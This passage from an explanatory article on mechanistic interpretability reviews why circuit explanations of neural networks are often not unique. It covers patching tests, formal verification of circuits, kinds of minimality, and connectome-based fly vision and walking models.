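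This works for predicting XOR outputs, since any of the 85 circuits predicts them correctly, but control is harder. Someone who thought b was the working part of the backup network would expect the output to fail without it, but removing b doesn't change the output. The reply therefore applies only to the predictions and interventions that someone has tested.

Another option is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more unit than another. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

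Suppose we patch the units outside the circuit in the backup network from another input instead of deleting them. If the circuit contains only b, we can run it on x = 0 with p held at 1, its value when x is 1. The output is then 1 instead of 0, so the circuit fails. A circuit containing only p passes, because b is 0 on every input. If two units are duplicates and either is enough, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), neither passes alone and the circuit has to include both. In these examples, the stricter test picks out the units that the intact network uses, but it doesn't settle which logic gate to call them.

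Another reply is that different circuits may be parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. The circuits came from inputs with rarer or more common tokens.

In the largest model, two circuits shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections when they came from tokens of similar frequency, and 36.6% when they came from tokens of different frequency. But connections found in only one frequency band's circuits were not specialised to that band. Adding them to the connections common to all bands improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

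To check that the method could detect a real difference, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the method found differences in both structure and function.

These results are good evidence against inferring separate mechanisms just because circuits look different. However, they apply only to whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The study did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component. The results also don't resolve the XOR case, where all 85 circuits give the right answers on the same inputs, including any that work only because of the deletions. Equal performance therefore can't establish that they are one mechanism.

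### Circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace sampled tests of a circuit with proofs. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use a program called a verifier to check whether any input in a continuous region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If the verifier proves that none does, the circuit is guaranteed to match the full network within that tolerance on all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

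Their "input guarantee" covers changes to the input while the units outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. Their "patching guarantee" covers every value those outside units can take over a region of inputs. In the backup network, with p fixed at zero, the circuit containing only b would get an input guarantee for every x, although the intact network never uses b. That circuit would fail the patching guarantee if the region includes both x = 0 and x = 1.

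On a network for handwritten digits, ordinary sampling found circuits that averaged 12.6 units in 0.3 seconds, but only 19.2% of them stayed within the tolerance across the whole input region. Circuits with an input guarantee averaged 15.8 units and took about ten minutes each. For patching, 58.0% of ordinary circuits held up with zero replacement and 55.7% with mean replacement. Circuits with a patching guarantee had 17.0 units, slightly fewer than the ordinary circuits from either method.

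Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example has two on/off inputs and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output combines all six by XOR and always equals x2.

| Type of minimality | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v1 to v5 |
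| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | v1 |

The circuit v1, v2, v3 is only locally minimal because v2 and v3 cancel, so we can remove both together but neither alone. Five circuits are subset-minimal: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Proving that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only such circuit.

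The smallest circuit can leave out a unit that the network uses. Here it contains only v1, but removing v2 from the intact network changes the output to x1 XOR x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1.

Each proof in the experiments covers one trained network, on small regions around chosen inputs and for a set tolerance. It doesn't show what the circuit computes, or whether the circuit would match the network on very different inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models. Faster verifiers would help, but a proof that one circuit works would still not rule out other circuits.

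### Every connection in a fly vision model

Testing every part of a network individually doesn't necessarily identify a working circuit. Dhawan (2026) tested this in *FlyHack* on a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and their connections. Other researchers had trained 50 versions of the network to estimate how an image moves across the eye.

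The model has 64 cell types and 604 connections between types, each of which represents many synapses. Dhawan removed all 604 connections one at a time in ten of the trained versions, using several replacement values, and ran each test three times. This ranked every connection by the effect of removing it alone, for the tested movies, without approximation.

He then kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still responded correctly to eight clips of moving stripes. To pass a clip, the model had to respond with roughly the right direction and strength, and its activity had to remain bounded. The median number of connections needed to pass six of the eight clips was 320, more than half of the total. A search that added the best connection at each step did not pass six clips within 60 connections in any of the ten versions.

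The experiment doesn't show whether the connections missing from these sets were backups or made small contributions that matter only in total.

The search did find small circuits when Dhawan replaced each removed connection with its average signal on the same movie. It succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 circuits had a path from the light-sensing cells to the part of the model that reads out motion. The others relied on information about the movie that the replacement values had put back in. This is an extreme case of the problem with replacement values described earlier, and a good reason to check that a proposed circuit connects the input to the output.

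Results also differed between versions trained on the same task. Silencing T4 and T5, cell types known to be involved in motion detection, reduced the score to two clips or fewer in 40 of the 50 versions, but two versions still passed six clips. Silencing these cells also removed eight of the readout's 34 inputs, so the lower scores don't show how much the rest of the circuit depended on them. Dhawan concludes that a claim based on one trained version applies only to that version.

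### A certified walking circuit

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested a circuit that other researchers had found in a simulation of fly walking. The circuit keeps 148 of the simulation's 4,604 neurons. The method always keeps 145 of these, the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons, because they are the input and output. The claim is therefore really about the other three, which are interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons).

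Mahdavi and colleagues ran each reduced network with 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters that they had not used in their search. They scored the loss of rhythmic motor activity on a scale from 0 to 1 and also checked whether the rhythm passed a fixed threshold:

| Neurons kept | Average loss | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The published 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| Without any one of the three interneurons | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
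| Without any two of them | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| With neuron 86 added | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| With neuron 86 in place of interneuron 1167 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |

By this standard, the circuit is therefore sufficient in the simulation, and it stops working if any of its three interneurons is removed. Mahdavi and colleagues call it "certified", meaning it passed a statistical test. They did not prove that it works for all parameter settings. With no failures in 32 runs, the failure rate is probably below about 9%. The average loss was well within their tolerance of 0.05, but the worst run lost 0.332. A bound that makes no assumptions about how the losses are distributed would only show that the true average is below about 0.23.

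They also showed only that the circuit needs all three of its interneurons, not that it is the smallest possible or the only one. They did not try all of the about 14.8 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 available. At a tolerance of 0.05, they found no other sufficient circuit of the same size. At 0.10, there were at least three sufficient circuits with 148 or 149 neurons, including the one in the last row of the table.

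The circuit a search finds also depends on how the task is defined. Mahdavi and colleagues searched again with two definitions of success, one based on the average rhythm of the active motor neurons and the other on how many motor neurons were rhythmic. Apart from the input and output neurons, the best circuits had ten and four neurons, with only three in common. Neither included interneuron 1167, although the published circuit fails without it.
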